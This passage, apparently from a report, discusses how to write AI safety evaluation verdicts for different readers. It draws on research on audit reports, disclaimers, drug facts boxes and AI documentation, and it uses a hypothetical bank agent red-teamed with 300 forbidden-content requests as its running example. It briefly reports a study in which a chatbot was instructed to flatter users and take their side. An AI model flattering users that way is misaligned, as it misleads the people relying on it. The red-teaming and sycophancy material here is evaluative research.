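In focus groups that Glen Gray and colleagues described in 2011, users of financial statements said they checked whether the audit opinion was clean and which firm had signed it, but didn't read the rest of the report. Length may not have been what stopped them, because the explanations were almost the same for every company and an experienced reader had little reason to read them again.

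More recent reports describe the areas of a company's accounts that were hardest to audit. Louis-Philippe Sirois and colleagues (2018) tracked readers' eye movements and found that people turned to those areas sooner and spent longer on them. When the auditor listed several such areas, people paid less attention to the rest of the accounts. Specific statements can therefore direct attention, but each one draws it away from something else. If an auditor of the bank's agent lists 15 omissions with equal prominence, readers may overlook the untested payments.

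Investors seem to have learned little from the more specific audit reports that Britain introduced in 2013. Elizabeth Gutierrez and colleagues (2018) found no significant change in how the stock market reacted to audit reports afterward. Investors may already have known about the risks from other sources. Buyers of AI systems have fewer such sources, so they could learn more from a coverage statement.

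### Do readers use stated limitations?

The most serious objection to coverage statements is that readers will skip the limitations or take their presence as a sign that the auditor was thorough. There is evidence for both effects.

When Yannis Bakos and colleagues (2014) tracked people shopping for software online, only one or two in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement. A board has more reason to read an audit than a shopper has to read a licence, but even experts may not become less confident in a result after reading about its limitations. Amélie Yavchitz and colleagues (2014) asked 300 researchers who had published clinical trials to read the summary of a medical review, and half saw a version with a section on the limits of the evidence. The two groups' confidence in the results differed by only about 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, a difference that chance could easily produce.

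Jakob Jensen's *Scientific Uncertainty in News Coverage of Cancer Research* (2008) supports the worry about apparent thoroughness. In an experiment with 601 people, readers found scientists more trustworthy when a news story reported the limits of their study, especially when the scientists themselves had pointed out those limits. The readers may have been right, since candour is some evidence of honesty, but an honest auditor can still have done too little testing. A bank can't tell from an auditor's candour whether anyone tested payments. De Almeida and colleagues' finding that a more detailed AI label raised trust also supports the worry.

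Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. AI auditors should still disclose who paid them, but disclosure doesn't make a conflict harmless.

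Disclaimers can also lead people to the wrong conclusion. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong (2012) reviewed 18 experiments relevant to compulsory advertising disclaimers, and judged the messages ineffective or harmful in all 15 that measured perceptions, attitudes or decisions. In their own experiment, 317 people compared advertisements for two dentists. A disclaimer required in Florida made people more likely to recommend the dentist without credentials in the relevant field.

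These results are strong evidence against standard cautions, such as "testing cannot find every problem", but weaker evidence against limitations that state what readers should conclude. Molly Mercer, Alan Palmiter and Ahmed Taha tested both kinds in *Worthless Warnings?* (2010), an experiment on advertisements for investment funds with high past returns. The usual warning, that past performance doesn't guarantee future results, had no effect on people's willingness to invest or on the returns they expected. A stronger warning, that high returns generally don't last, worked much better.

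For the bank's agent, the usual warning would be "The evaluation did not include tool use." A stronger version would be "We did not test payments, so this result gives no reason to let the agent make them." Readers are also less likely to mistake this version for a sign of rigour, because it specifies a decision that the result does not support.

There is less evidence on where to place a coverage statement. In a laboratory experiment by Michael Wogalter and colleagues (1987), more people put on safety equipment when the warning came before the instructions than when it came after. But K.-M. Chong and Gary Pflugrath (2008) varied the length of audit reports, the position of the opinion and the plainness of the language, and found little effect on the expectation gap. Putting the most important omission in the same sentence as the conclusion seems best, mainly because people then can't quote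 one without the other. None of these experiments tested a coverage statement for an AI system.

A coverage statement can also work if only a few specialists read it and act on it. Insurers, journalists and rival auditors can look for omissions and tell everyone else. Most readers probably skipped the couple of paragraphs on redactions in METR's November assessment, but because METR printed them, Byrne's committee knew there was evidence to ask for.

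## Writing the verdict for the person who must decide

A parliamentary committee can ask for the confidential evidence behind a verdict, while someone installing an agent can only accept or refuse the agent and choose its permissions. Neither needs the whole assessment. A writer who knows what the reader must decide can work out which parts would change that decision.

### A drafting procedure

The following six steps use the bank's agent as the example.

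1. Name the decision, including who will make it and what the alternatives are. The bank could let the agent make payments, limit it to answering questions or keep its current system.
2. State the strongest claim that the evidence supports. One check is whether the sentence would still be true if the agent failed tomorrow in a way that nobody had tested. "None of our 300 attempts produced forbidden content" passes this check, and "the agent resists attack" fails it.
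3. Put the number and its conditions in one sentence. Here that means 300 single messages in English, no successes, and an upper bound of 1% on the success rate of similar attempts.
4. Assign a tier only if it has a definition and triggers an action. If the bank would do the same thing at "low" and at "medium", leave the tier out.
5. Put the most important untested risk beside the conclusion. For each omission, ask how bad a failure could be and whether this reader is about to use the system in that way. For the bank, payments come first.
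6. Say what the reader should do about that risk, such as having an employee approve each payment. A writer with no authority to give advice can at least name the decision that the result does not support.

The second step requires the strongest claim because a writer can also be too cautious. Three hundred clean attempts are very good evidence that the agent gives in to fewer than one such request in twenty. The bank won't learn this if the writer says only that testing can't find every problem.

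Sometimes the first two steps show that the evidence is barely relevant to the decision. The bank is asking about payments, but the testers looked only at text. The verdict should then open by stating that mismatch, because a reader who sees "0 of 300" first may stop reading there.

The fourth step would eliminate many tiers now in use. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies, and every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions such as pausing development. Some companies have since revised their policies, but a board can't predict what follows from a tier that uses wording like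 this.

### Choosing and combining formats

| Format | What the reader learns | The error it invites | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass label | Someone ran a check and found nothing disqualifying | Treating untested behaviour as safe | Many items, quick decisions and limited harm from a miss |
| Numeric score | How often something happened in the test | Applying the rate to other attackers, uses or versions | Comparing systems on the same test, or following one system over time |
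| Severity tier | How serious someone judged the danger or capability to be | Giving the word one's own meaning | When people have agreed in advance what each tier requires |
| Coverage statement | Which uses the evidence bears on | Taking candour for safety, or skipping the text | Single decisions with high stakes |

Adding a second format helps only if it supplies what the first one leaves out. The bank could still apply both parts of "pass (0 of 300)" to payments, even though it looks more informative than "pass". Adding a "low" tier based on the same 300 attempts would be worse, because one narrow test would then look like three favourable findings.

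A coverage statement corrects the main error of both passes and scores. There may be room for only one specific limitation beside an install button, but one is much better than none. Each tier still needs its own definition and action, because a success rate doesn't include either.

A coverage statement also needs to say what the result does not support. Some readers can't judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and a well-defined tier gives them a judgement that the list of tests lacks.

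### Evidence from drug facts boxes

Medicine has the best evidence on whether short, structured summaries help people decide. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) describes a one-page table that gives the chance of each benefit and side effect with and without a drug. The box for Abilify, when added to an antidepressant, shows that 11% more patients had a clinically important improvement on the drug than on a placebo, and that 21% more developed severe restlessness. The advertisement that Schwartz and Woloshin examined gave no figures on benefit.

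The table below gives the main results from randomised trials of such boxes, of short explanations and of plain tables.

| What people compared | Measure | With the box, explanation or table | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heartburn drugs (231 US adults) | Chose the better drug | 68% | 31% |
| Two heart drugs | Correctly identified how far one drug cut heart-attack risk | 72% | 9% |
| Two cholesterol drugs (2,944 US adults) | Chose the one shown to reduce heart attacks | 71% | 59% |
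| An old and a new heartburn drug, equally effective (same 2,944) | Chose the older one | 53% | 34% |
| Treatment or no treatment, with the same facts in a table or in text (2,305 UK adults) | Answered questions correctly | 80% | 70% |

In the first two trials, the comparison groups saw ordinary advertisements, which lacked the figures in the box. Wiencke reports in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* that 65% of the comparison group in the heart-drug trial overestimated the benefit at least tenfold. These trials therefore show that people can use good figures when they have them, but not that the box's layout made the difference. Schwartz and Woloshin also had a commercial interest as co-founders and shareholders of the company Informulary.

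The last trial varied only the layout. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, gave one group a table and the other text, with identical information about flu vaccines or antibiotics for ear infections. The table improved understanding by ten percentage points, with similar gains at every level of education. Six weeks later, people who had seen the table remembered only slightly more, with 30% of answers correct against 28%. The table didn't change people's trust or choices, possibly because neither option was clearly better.

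The two trials with 2,944 people are the most relevant to safety verdicts because they tested short explanations of what the evidence had not established. One explanation was that an improved laboratory measurement doesn't always mean better health, and the other was that it takes time to establish whether a new drug is safe. Many people overestimated what drug approval establishes. According to Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*, 39% believed that the US regulator, the FDA, approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% believed that it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

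A writer could adapt both explanations for an AI agent. A benchmark score is a proxy for behaviour in use, much as cholesterol is a proxy for heart attack risk, and a newly released agent has a short track record.

Some participants also received advice, such as to ask for a drug with a longer record, and chose no better than those who got only the explanation. This seems to count against the sixth step of the procedure, but participants were choosing between two drugs, and each explanation pointed clearly to one of them. The bank has more options and may not think to demand access for testers unless the verdict suggests it.

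The medical trials also help with how to word numbers. Schwartz and Woloshin found that percentages alone worked as well as percentages with frequencies, and sometimes better. In Brick and colleagues' trial, about 8% of commenters wrote about sample size, often because they thought "out of 100" meant that researchers had studied only 100 people. A safety verdict may contain both a count of attempts and an estimated rate, so "0 of 300 attempts" followed by "upper bound 1%" is less likely to be misread than "0 in 300, or up to 1 in 100".

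It is unclear how far these findings transfer, because most participants were members of the public making imaginary choices. *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats*, a review of summaries for the panels that write clinical guidelines, provides a little evidence on professionals. In one small trial it covers, a summary table raised the share of readers who answered correctly from 44% to 93% on a question about risk without treatment, and from 11% to 87% on one about risk with treatment.

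A bigger difference is that the bank lacks comparison data. A facts box draws on trials that compared people who took the drug with people who didn't. The bank has no figures for how often its own employees make wrong payments under the same conditions, so it can't tell whether the agent would be an improvement. A developer can also change an agent overnight, unlike a drug, which stays the same after approval.

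The most important cells in a table about an AI system may be the empty ones. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) suggests leaving cells visibly empty where evidence is missing, and says this could even make a source more credible. For the agent, a row might read "Payments: not tested". The idea is reasonable, but the trials above don't show whether people notice such a row.

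*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar summary for AI, the AI Risk Report Card. The card covers the severity of possible harm, the uncertainty, and the strength of the knowledge behind the estimate. Wilson and colleagues reviewed fairness evaluations of AI hiring tools and found that 75% of the time, researchers gave results with no estimate of how much those results might vary. They have not yet tested the card on readers.

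### What the law already requires

Several laws make developers write about remaining risk, for different readers.

| Rule | Who writes | Who reads | What the writer must cover | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems | Mainly the provider and the authorities | Why the residual risk of each hazard, and of the whole system, is acceptable | 2 December 2027 for most listed uses; August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
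| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The same providers | Deployers, meaning organisations that use the system | Purpose, tested accuracy, limitations, and known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks | The same dates |
| Model Report under the EU code of practice | Companies that sign the code and whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | Why the risks are acceptable, with what safety margin, and when that reasoning would stop holding | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
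| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million | The public | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | January 2026 |

The EU AI Act's deadlines changed in 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval of the amendments on 29 June. Most high-risk uses listed in the Act now have until December 2027 to comply, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). An earlier article, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), reports that the risk management duties stay the same. The Act is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

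None of these rules requires a verdict in a particular form, and Article 13 doesn't expressly require a list of what wasn't tested. A sentence in the Commission's 2021 proposal would have required providers to communicate residual risks to users, but the final Article 9 replaces it with a reference to the information in Article 13. A provider could therefore describe every foreseeable circumstance it knows about and still not mention that testers never saw the agent make a payment.

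The bank may not benefit from the high-risk rules anyway, because the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but not making payments for them. Mills notes that deployers who repurpose a system for a high-risk use take on the provider's duties. If the bank later has the agent decide who gets a loan, the bank itself would therefore have to carry out the Article 9 risk management.

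SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Within that scope, it forbids materially false or misleading statements, except reasonable ones made in good faith. Developers may redact trade secrets and security information, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow. A developer that violates its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but what counts as a violation is legally unclear, as Stelling and colleagues point out, and a framework with vague tiers is hard to violate.

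Medicine also shows that a mandatory document can omit important information. Drug companies draft the labels for their drugs in the United States, and the FDA reviews them. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which labels for new cancer drugs mentioned fewer than half of the uncertainties that FDA reviewers had considered important to the decision. Providers of AI systems will write their own instructions under Article 13, and they will have the same incentive to leave out doubts.

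### The 300 attempts, written for four readers

Wang and colleagues observe that doctors, patients and insurers need different facts from the same drug trials. An insurer asks whether a new drug is worth more than existing ones, while a patient wants to know whether daily life will improve. The test of the agent can likewise support four different verdicts. In this hypothetical example, the testers devised all 300 attempts separately and the developer paid for the work.

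For someone installing the agent:

"Outside testers sent version 2.1 of this agent 300 messages in English asking for content that its developer forbids, and none worked. They did not test what it does with your email, files or money. It is safer to leave those permissions off unless you can check each action before it happens."

This version omits the upper bound because a user would choose the same permissions at 1% as at 0.5%. It uses "your email, files or money" instead of "tool use", a term many users won't know. The developer could protect users who skip the text by turning those permissions off by default.

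For the bank:

"We did not test whether the agent can safely move customers' money or serve them in Spanish, so our results give you no reason to let it do either. Over two weeks, we sent version 2.1, with the developer's filters on, 300 single messages in English asking for forbidden content, and none succeeded (95% upper bound on the success rate: 1%). The developer refused to let us test the agent's tools. Before you buy, we recommend asking for that access and having someone test payments in Spanish. If you use the agent for payments before that test, an employee should approve each one."

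The bank has a planned use, so its version starts with the mismatch. It also explains who caused the mismatch, because the bank, unlike the user, can respond to the refusal by making access a condition of the purchase.

For the developer's board, which must approve the release:

"We advise against releasing the agent with its tools switched on, because management refused to let us test them. The board can order management to give us access. A text-only release is a separate decision. None of our 300 single messages in English produced forbidden content, but the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1%, or 1,000 successes in every 100,000 similar attempts. We did not test other languages or longer conversations."

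The board is responsible for all the agent's users, so it needs the bound at the scale of a public release. It is also the only one of the four that can directly overrule the refusal. Separating the two releases lets the board approve one and reject the other.

For a regulator:

"We reach no conclusion on whether the agent is safe to release. From 5 to 16 October 2026, two testers sent 300 single messages in English through the API to version 2.1, with the developer's filters on. Each was devised separately and asked for forbidden content. A person read every reply and found that none of the messages had succeeded (95% upper bound of 1% on the success rate). We did not test other languages or longer conversations, and the developer refused us access to the agent's tools. The developer told us that customers get this version, but we did not check that claim. It paid for the test and read a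 draft, but asked for no cuts. Our work falls below the lowest AI Assurance Level. We can supply all 300 messages and replies."

A regulator needs to check the work, compare it with tests of other systems and decide whether to use its legal powers, so it gets the dates, the payment and the offer of raw data. It gets no advice on release, because the release decision depends on the law as well as the test.

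Writers do best to start with the regulator's full version, then cut it down for other readers and check that no shorter version makes a claim the full one doesn't support. The AAIMES Network recommends a similar layered approach. The public versions should link to the full one unless it contains material that would help an attacker.

### A bad version

The same test could also produce this:

"Independent experts rigorously tested the agent over two weeks. It proved highly robust, with a 0% attack success rate, and we assess the overall risk as low. As with any AI system, testing cannot rule out every vulnerability."

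| Words | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Independent experts" | The developer paid them and refused access to the tools | Disclose both facts |
| "rigorously tested … over two weeks" | An adverb and a duration replace any account of the work | "300 single messages in English" |
| "highly robust" | A result for one kind of attack becomes a quality of the agent | "None of our 300 attempts succeeded" |
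| "0% attack success rate" | Readers can't see the number of attempts or the upper bound | "0 of 300 attempts (95% upper bound: 1%)" |
| "overall risk as low" | The tier has no definition and triggers nothing, and "overall" includes untested payments | Leave it out |
| "As with any AI system, testing cannot rule out every vulnerability" | The caution fits every test, and makes an avoidable gap sound inevitable | "The developer refused to let us test payments" |

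Most of these phrases are defensible on their own, but together they would mislead the bank because they leave out every fact that might have made it hesitate.

### Too much to read, or too useful to lawyers?

Some readers will find even the bank's five sentences too long, and medical research gives them some support. *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information*, a review of ways to show patients their outlook, found that people generally understood displays better when they contained less. For example, they understood diagrams of two treatments better than diagrams of four. A table worked better than plain text in only one of three comparisons, so a writer can't count on a table to make a long account easy to follow.

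But people can cope with a moderate amount of detail. Schwartz and Woloshin describe a test in which 274 people read a box with nine rows and two columns of data and, on average, answered four out of five questions correctly. The three sentences for someone installing the agent contain far less detail.

Cutting the text creates another danger, because many people will read only the shortest version, and whoever chooses the one limitation it mentions has a lot of influence. A developer might choose the lack of testing in Icelandic and leave a more serious limitation, about payments, to page 40. The assessor should choose the limitation, and publishing the full list of omissions lets others see whether the choice was fair.

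The worry about legal cover is harder to dismiss. Once a company has written "we did not test payments", it can blame the buyer for any loss. There is a precedent in US securities law, which since 1995 has protected many company forecasts that come with "meaningful cautionary statements". This gives companies a reason to list every risk they can think of. But courts have often refused to count boilerplate as meaningful, so even under this law a specific caution protects a company better than a general one.

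A warning also doesn't always protect the provider from liability. Article 9 requires providers to first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, not just tell the deployer about them. US product law similarly tends not to accept a warning as a substitute for a reasonably safe design. The EU's new product liability directive, due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software and stops companies from using a contract to escape liability to injured people.

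These protections would do little for the bank, whose losses would mostly be financial and whose contract would largely decide who pays. Naming a specific omission helps the bank more than a vague caution does. It is evidence that the developer knew about the gap, and the bank can use it before signing to ask the developer to allow the test, accept liability for wrong payments or lower the price.

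## Testing whether readers draw the right conclusion

The bank can bargain over the untested payments only if its staff notice the omission and see that it affects them. The writers of a verdict already know what they meant, so they can't easily judge whether readers will notice. They can find out by showing a draft to people like the bank's staff and asking them what they would do.

Asking readers whether they trust or like a text is easier than testing what they conclude from it, but the answers can mislead. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes a system that warns people about scams. After using it, participants rated their trust in AI safety advice at 4.60 out of 5, up from 3.89. No participant's rating fell on any of the four questions. Because people who want to please an experimenter produce the same pattern,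 the researchers found this suspicious and gave more weight to what participants did after a warning.

The result can also depend on which attitude the researchers measure. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, had 418 people in the UK judge 15 AI predictions about skin lesions. Some participants had learned beforehand that small distortions of an image could change the AI's answer. This affected their ratings of individual predictions but had no reliable effect on their scores on a general trust questionnaire. With only the questionnaire, the researchers might have concluded that the disclosure had no effect. The study didn't test whether participants would act on the predictions.

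### Warning labels on a flattering chatbot

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured both attitudes and something closer to decisions. In this preregistered experiment, 2,610 people each discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The mildest stated only that the chatbot was AI. The second added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third also warned that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

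The mildest banner had no detectable effect on any measure. The table shows how the other two groups differed from the group with no label, in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), with 95% intervals for the last two rows.

| Measure | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
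| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Even the largest of these effects (−0.18) is small. About 57% of the people who saw no label trusted the chatbot more than the average person who saw the warning did. The warnings had no statistically significant effect on the last two measures, which capture the chatbot's influence.

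The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. People's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08 or 0.09, nearly as much as their trust in the chatbot's performance (0.11), although only the fall in trust was statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter. The intervals for the fall in belief extend to 0.19 and 0.20, so the experiment does not rule out a small benefit. It also measured influence through statements such as "I should apologize for what happened", without checking whether anyone apologised.

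Stronger warnings may lower trust further without helping people decide. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on health information with 500 people. It compared the usual one-line disclaimer with a series of cards explaining the risks of language models. Average trust was 2.73 out of 5 with the cards and 3.13 with the disclaimer, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. People who read the cards were no more confident about when to rely on AI. They also had to rate each card's importance and write a short reflection, and this extra attention may explain part of the difference in trust. The experiment didn't measure what people went on to do.

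Warnings can improve decisions. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered difficult questions with advice from a language model, and a disclaimer that stayed on the screen helped people decide when to follow the advice on logic questions from a law school admission test. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a later review, is less positive about this experiment and concludes that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. People's confidence in the experiment generally rose more when they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice, which is a reason not to judge a text by how confident its readers feel.

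### User studies of AI documentation

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-page summary of an AI system's risks, benefits, data and safeguards. The researchers tested the card on 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public. Each person read the card for one supermarket system and a full report for another. One system recognised customers' faces at the checkout, and the other read number plates in the car park. After each document, participants wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. Two of the researchers scored the emails without knowing which document the writer had just read.

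| Readers | Email quality out of 5, card | Report | Time taken, card | Report | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 3.53 | 2.17 | 6 min 5 s | 7 min 40 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 3.59 | 2.31 | 7 min 24 s | 9 min 55 s | 58% |
| Public | 2.92 | 1.91 | 5 min 26 s | 6 min 34 s | 70% |

The emails are a better test of comprehension than a rating would be, because people had to use what they had read. But emails earned marks for covering risks, benefits and safeguards, and the card has a section for each. Bogucka and colleagues also let participants support or oppose the system and scored neither choice as correct, so a well-argued email in favour of a dangerous system could have earned full marks.

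Experiments on model cards have the same gap. *RiskRAG* (2025) tests risk reports that a language model compiles from similar models' cards and records of past incidents. Its first study measured the opinions and preferences of 50 developers, who compared such a report with the risk sections of an ordinary model card. They rated the new report higher, for example 4.08 against 3.08 out of 5 for clear advice on reducing risks, and 74% preferred it.

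The second study came closer to measuring reliance. It asked 115 developers, designers and media professionals to choose between two models, then showed them a past incident and a risk report and let them switch. Among developers, 82% switched after reading the new reports and 76% after reading ordinary cards, a difference of two people among 38. The researchers deliberately chose two models where neither was the right choice, so they couldn't tell whether switching was an improvement. Developers and designers explained their choices better after reading the new reports. Developers and media professionals also became less confident after reading either kind of report, which the researchers attribute partly to more careful thinking.

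Several other projects measured only what people thought of a document. In a pilot of a restructured model card, *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025), 93.5% of responses favoured the new card for quick comprehension, but this figure doesn't measure how well readers understood it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gives non-technical readers a plain summary with the fields "What it measures", "Main caveat" and "Intended for", and reports positive feedback from interviews. One person interviewed for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) asked how many people would read so much information while doing their jobs, which a preference survey doesn't measure.

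*What's documented in AI?* (2024) provides some evidence on actual behaviour. It reports that downloads rose moderately after researchers added detailed cards to models on Hugging Face. Download counts don't show whether people found models that suited them or were simply reassured by the longer cards.

None of these studies measured over-trust. The trials of drug facts boxes could count good decisions because one of the drugs was better. A test of safety verdicts also needs a right answer to compare readers' conclusions with.

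### An experiment on all four formats

Searches of papers posted on the preprint server arXiv in 2025 and 2026 found no experiment comparing a pass label, a score, a severity tier and a coverage statement for the same AI safety result. An older study, or one published elsewhere, may exist. Wilson and colleagues leave it to future research to test their report card on readers and compare it with other formats.

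A suitable experiment could ask people to decide for the bank whether an agent should make payments for Spanish-speaking customers. The researchers would invent the agents, so they would know which ones were faulty. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) used hypothetical models for similar reasons and asked people to recommend or reject them. All three agents in the next table have passed their tests.

| Agent | Test behind the passing result | What the agent really does | What accepting it means |
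|---|---|---|---|
| Well tested | 3,000 payments in Spanish, no errors | Almost never makes a mistake | A good decision |
| Tested on the wrong task | 3,000 text messages in English, no forbidden replies | Sends one payment in 50 to the wrong account | Over-trust |
| Barely tested | 30 payments in Spanish, no errors | Sends one payment in 50 to the wrong account | Over-trust |

The last result is realistic, since an agent that gets one payment in 50 wrong has a 55% chance of making no mistakes in 30 payments.

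The researchers would randomly assign each reader to one verdict format. Every format would describe the same tests, and assessors who don't know which agents are faulty would write the verdicts. Otherwise the researchers could decide the outcome by choosing a reassuring tier or an alarming coverage statement.

Each reader would judge the well-tested agent and one of the faulty ones, in random order, and choose one of four actions:

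- **Accept:** let the agent make payments on its own.
- **Restrict:** have an employee approve each payment.
- **Investigate:** pay for more testing and wait for the result.
- **Reject:** keep the current system.

Investigating has to cost something, or a sensible reader would always choose it. The researchers could pay a bonus for good decisions and deduct part of it for each investigation.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI predictions and under-reliance as rejecting correct ones. Here, the corresponding errors are accepting the faulty agent and rejecting the well-tested one. The researchers should report the two separately, because a frightening text could reduce wrongful acceptance by making people reject everything. They should also report how many readers restricted or investigated the well-tested agent, since those choices are less serious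 than rejection but still take up the bank's time.

The pass label is the same for all three agents, so readers can't use it to tell them apart. The score distinguishes the barely tested agent, at "0 of 30", but is "0 of 3,000" for both of the others. Only the coverage statement has enough information to identify both faulty agents. It may still not do best, because readers may skip it or take its disclosure of gaps as a sign of safety. They may also reject the well-tested agent because its statement lists some omissions. To test for this, that statement should include an omission that doesn't matter to the bank, such as Portuguese.

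If the coverage statement did best, its length or cautious tone might be the reason. A fifth group could read an equally long text of standard cautions. If that group rejected the well-tested agent more often without accepting fewer faulty ones, caution alone would not explain the coverage statement's success.

Other details could also distort the result. In Ventura and colleagues' experiment, the particular predictions people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how closely their trust matched the AI's performance, while the information they received beforehand explained about 3%. The bank experiment therefore needs several versions of each agent, spread evenly across the formats. The agents' descriptions also shouldn't reveal how good the agents are, because labels may lose their effect when that is already clear. Fischer and colleagues mention a theory that labels affect trust most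 for moderately trustworthy systems and little for systems that already seem very good or very bad.

Readers shouldn't learn whether their first decision was right before they make the second, because a bank reading one verdict gets no such feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that feedback made people far more discerning. With feedback, a consistently helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without it, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. Unlike the bank, people in many of the alarm experiments had such feedback.

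After readers have made both decisions, the researchers could take the verdicts away and ask them whether the testers had examined payments. A reader who missed the omission needs a clearer text, while one who noticed it and still accepted the agent may need to know why it matters. Asking before the decisions would draw attention to payments and spoil the test. The researchers can ask for a trust rating last, to check whether attitudes and decisions changed together.

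### How many readers it needs

Suppose 60% of readers accept a faulty agent after a pass label, and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 45% with another format. They accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (a two-sided test) and want an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size. The number of readers per group is then

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

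where *p*₁ is 0.60, *p*₂ is 0.45 and *p̄* is their average, 0.525. The top of the fraction comes to about 3.89 and the bottom is 0.0225, so each group needs about 173 readers, or 692 for four formats. Zhou and colleagues excluded 7.4% of their participants for failing an attention check. At that rate, the researchers would have to recruit about 750.

That total allows for only one planned comparison. Comparing each of the other three formats with the pass label creates three chances of a false result. A simple correction divides the 5% by three, which raises the requirement to about 231 readers per group. Detecting a smaller difference, such as a fall from 60% to 55%, takes about 1,530 readers per group even without the correction.

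Researchers need a separate sample-size calculation for needless rejection. To detect a rise from 10% to 20%, they need about 199 readers per group. With only 173, they might find that a format reduces over-trust but miss that it doubles needless rejection.

It would be hard to find 692 people who buy AI systems for banks, so researchers could run the main experiment on office workers from the general public, then repeat part of it with specialists. But if they recruited 65 specialists, as many as Bogucka and colleagues had in each professional group, and split them between two formats, they could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a fall from 60% to about 25%.

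Members of the public may read more carefully in a paid study than a busy manager would at work. To make the task more realistic, the researchers could put the verdict in a folder with the agent's price, features and contract, set a time limit and let participants choose what to open. The researchers would also learn how many participants never reached the coverage statement. Participants still wouldn't risk losing a customer's money, so the differences between formats would be more informative than the exact acceptance rates.

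### A version for ten readers

A team that has to publish a verdict next week can still test it on ten people. These people should resemble the intended readers and know nothing about the assessment, which rules out the testers' colleagues.

The team gives five of the ten readers the draft in its final format and asks each one separately what they would do and why. It then takes the draft away and asks what the testers examined and left out. After fixing the problems, it repeats the test with the other five. *RiskRAG* followed a similar process, meeting developers one at a time and revising its report after every three or four.

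For the bank's verdict, the team might decide in advance to rewrite the text if even one reader says they would let the agent make payments unsupervised and gives the test as the reason. The reader's explanation shows what to change. Someone who says "they tested it for two weeks" has taken the duration as a sign of thoroughness, so the team could move the duration further down or delete it.

Ten readers are enough to reveal common misreadings. If 30% of the intended audience would misunderstand a sentence, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the first five readers will do so. If only 5% would misunderstand it, the chance is 23%, and even a test with ten readers of the same text would miss the problem more often than not. If ten people read the same draft and none of them misreads it, as much as 26% of the audience could still do so, by the same calculation used for the upper bound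 on the agent's failures.

Such a small test can't show which of two formats is better. Suppose four of five readers accept the agent after a pass label and only one of five does so after a coverage statement. Even if the format made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in five. Similarly, if the five readers in the second round of testing do better than the five in the first, the rewrite may have helped, or they may have been more careful readers.

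## Correcting a verdict that no longer holds

A verdict that every test reader understood in October can mislead the bank in December, because the developer may have updated the agent since then or the bank's own staff may have given it new permissions.

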